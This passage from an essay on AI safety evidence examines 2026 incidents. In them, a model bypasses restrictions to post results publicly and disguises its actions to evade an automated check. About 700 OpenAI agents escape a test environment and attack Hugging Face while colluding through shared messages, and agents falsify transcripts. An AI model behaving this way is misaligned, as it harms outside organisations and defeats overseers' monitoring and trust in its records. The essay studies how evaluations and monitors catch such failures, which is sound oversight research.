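The study simulated deployment with larger samples from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users behave differently from testers, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. The method also assumes that the worst prompts in the test are milder versions of the worst ones in use. A schemer that waits for one particular opportunity might have an elicitation probability close to zero on every test prompt, and the curve would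 not predict what it would do when the opportunity came.

### A model that posted its work in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods and has disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI had run its existing evaluations and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. The model then behaved in ways those evaluations had not captured.

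In one case, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model, which is close to an AI researcher's work, and it made a real improvement. It was told to post the results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it followed the public benchmark's rules, which asked for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up on this step. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and several later record-setting entries built on it.

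In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and wrote in its comments and reasoning that the aim was to get past the check. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a monitor that judged one action at a time was a poor safeguard.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. According to OpenAI, doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures. This is some evidence that tests built from real incidents can predict outcomes. OpenAI also replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and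 OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replay covered only known kinds of failure, so it is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI later used for its planted-flag test of Astra. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

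OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. The safety of the exercise therefore depended on the judgement that the test environment would contain the agents. But in late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet and leave messages for each other without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

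After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed some of the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found new routes within days and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The leaders who handled the outage either did not know what the earlier team had seen or did not understand its significance.

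METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the trouble began with agents whose tasks were impossible. These agents already knew how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they gained nothing from the attack.

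Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the environment, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

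The agents divided up the work and shared their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together they achieved something none of them could have managed alone. Almost all the tests described so far examine one copy of a model at a time, so a company that runs thousands of AI researchers in parallel could test each copy carefully and still be surprised by what they do as a group.

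### Faults in the test and faults around it

The ExploitGym runs combined a test that provoked misconduct with safeguards too weak to prevent real harm. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on their message board. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, would probably have prevented much of the trouble. The safeguards were weak because agents could communicate with each other and reach the internet, and nobody stopped the runs when the warnings came.

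Fixing all of this would have protected Hugging Face but left the model just as prone to cheat. A model that was not prone to cheat could have worked in the same leaky environment without harming anyone. A developer that wants to prevent the next attack should therefore fix the environment first, while one deciding how far to trust the model should pay more attention to why it tried to get out.

The long-running model's public submission also happened during an internal evaluation. The restrictions failed, and the older tests had been too short to reveal how persistent the model would be. Anthropic has disclosed a comparable problem, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. The misconfiguration was a fault in the test environment, but it does not explain why the models continued once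 they were dealing with real systems. They may have mistaken those systems for part of the exercise.

These cases combine features of constructed and deployment evidence. The testers set the task, but the consequences were real and unplanned. Because the target was real, a critic can't object that the harm was only simulated, as they could with a honeypot. The evidence is still weaker than a honeypot's in one respect, since a hacking exercise gives a model some reason to treat hacking as wanted. That explanation plainly doesn't apply to some of OpenAI's agents, which wrote that they were attacking an outside company.

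The rate of misconduct is also weak evidence of how often an agent would attack someone during a customer's coding task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked, but many of those had impossible tasks and had read messages urging them to help. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

An AI system that studies other models, though, would work on internal infrastructure, alongside many copies of itself, and often on problems that may have no solution. The test environment is closer to these conditions than ChatGPT is, so test results may predict the system's conduct better than millions of harmless conversations with the public.

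### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In all these cases, a failure got past the developer's precautions. By contrast, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra changed the decision, so there is no public outcome to compare with the prediction. The model might have caused serious harm, or its misconduct might have been rare and easy to contain. Developers who release only the models that pass can eventually learn how many bad models their tests miss, but not how many good ones the tests wrongly reject.

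A developer could partly fill this gap by using a rejected model inside the company under close supervision and recording whether the predicted misconduct appears. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to be careful, since it came from a model that OpenAI was using only internally.

### What a record of real use leaves out

A record of real use contains only the failures that somebody noticed, though it seems more trustworthy than constructed evidence because nobody staged it. OpenAI took eight days to detect a sign of the attack on Hugging Face, and by then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. To understand the causes, OpenAI searched old training records with a monitor it had improved using hindsight, and found that cheating had been rising. Anyone who had counted known incidents in June would have thought the model's record much cleaner than it was.

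Such a record can change quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote in an essay on its long-running model that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks before. The statement covered one model under a new monitor and may well have been accurate. On the same day, other OpenAI staff established that the company's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face a week earlier.

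Agents can also tamper with the record. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale, but a developer that judges AI researchers by their logs needs to keep those logs where the AI researchers can't change them.

The public sees even less, because companies decide most of what to disclose. METR's investigation was unusually open. Three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except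 where the report notes it. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. They also say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editorial choices, but they stand by their findings.

The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would establish whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. These investigations could take weeks or months, and the law may not compel companies to allow them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

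Voluntary reports have the same weakness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for revealing a lot of new, sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. He finds the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic has not left out the worst. Readers can't check that assumption. A company that admits more mistakes than its competitors may also look less safe than they do.

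Independent cases are scarce too. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on one model and encouraged one another, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. Evidence of good behaviour has the same limit. If four successive models showed no sign of scheming in millions of conversations each, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such models that scheme would still be about 53 percent. The conversations are strong evidence of how those four models answer users, but they cover only four examples of what the developer's training methods produce.

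Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, possibly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions. A developer that watches a new model for two weeks may therefore measure a rate that no longer holds two months later.

The most serious gap, which any track record has, is that a scheming model may behave well until the stakes are high. Real use is less likely than a honeypot to make such a model suspicious. When asked, GPT-5.2 judged only about 5 percent of real conversations to be tests. But a scheming model may have nothing to gain from sabotaging a recipe or a routine bug fix, whether or not it suspects a test.

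None of the 2026 incidents seems to involve that kind of patience. The agents cheated on ordinary tests and often wrote down what they were doing, which let investigators reconstruct it. This gives some hope that such dispositions will show up in small matters first. One of METR's investigators is less confident, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.
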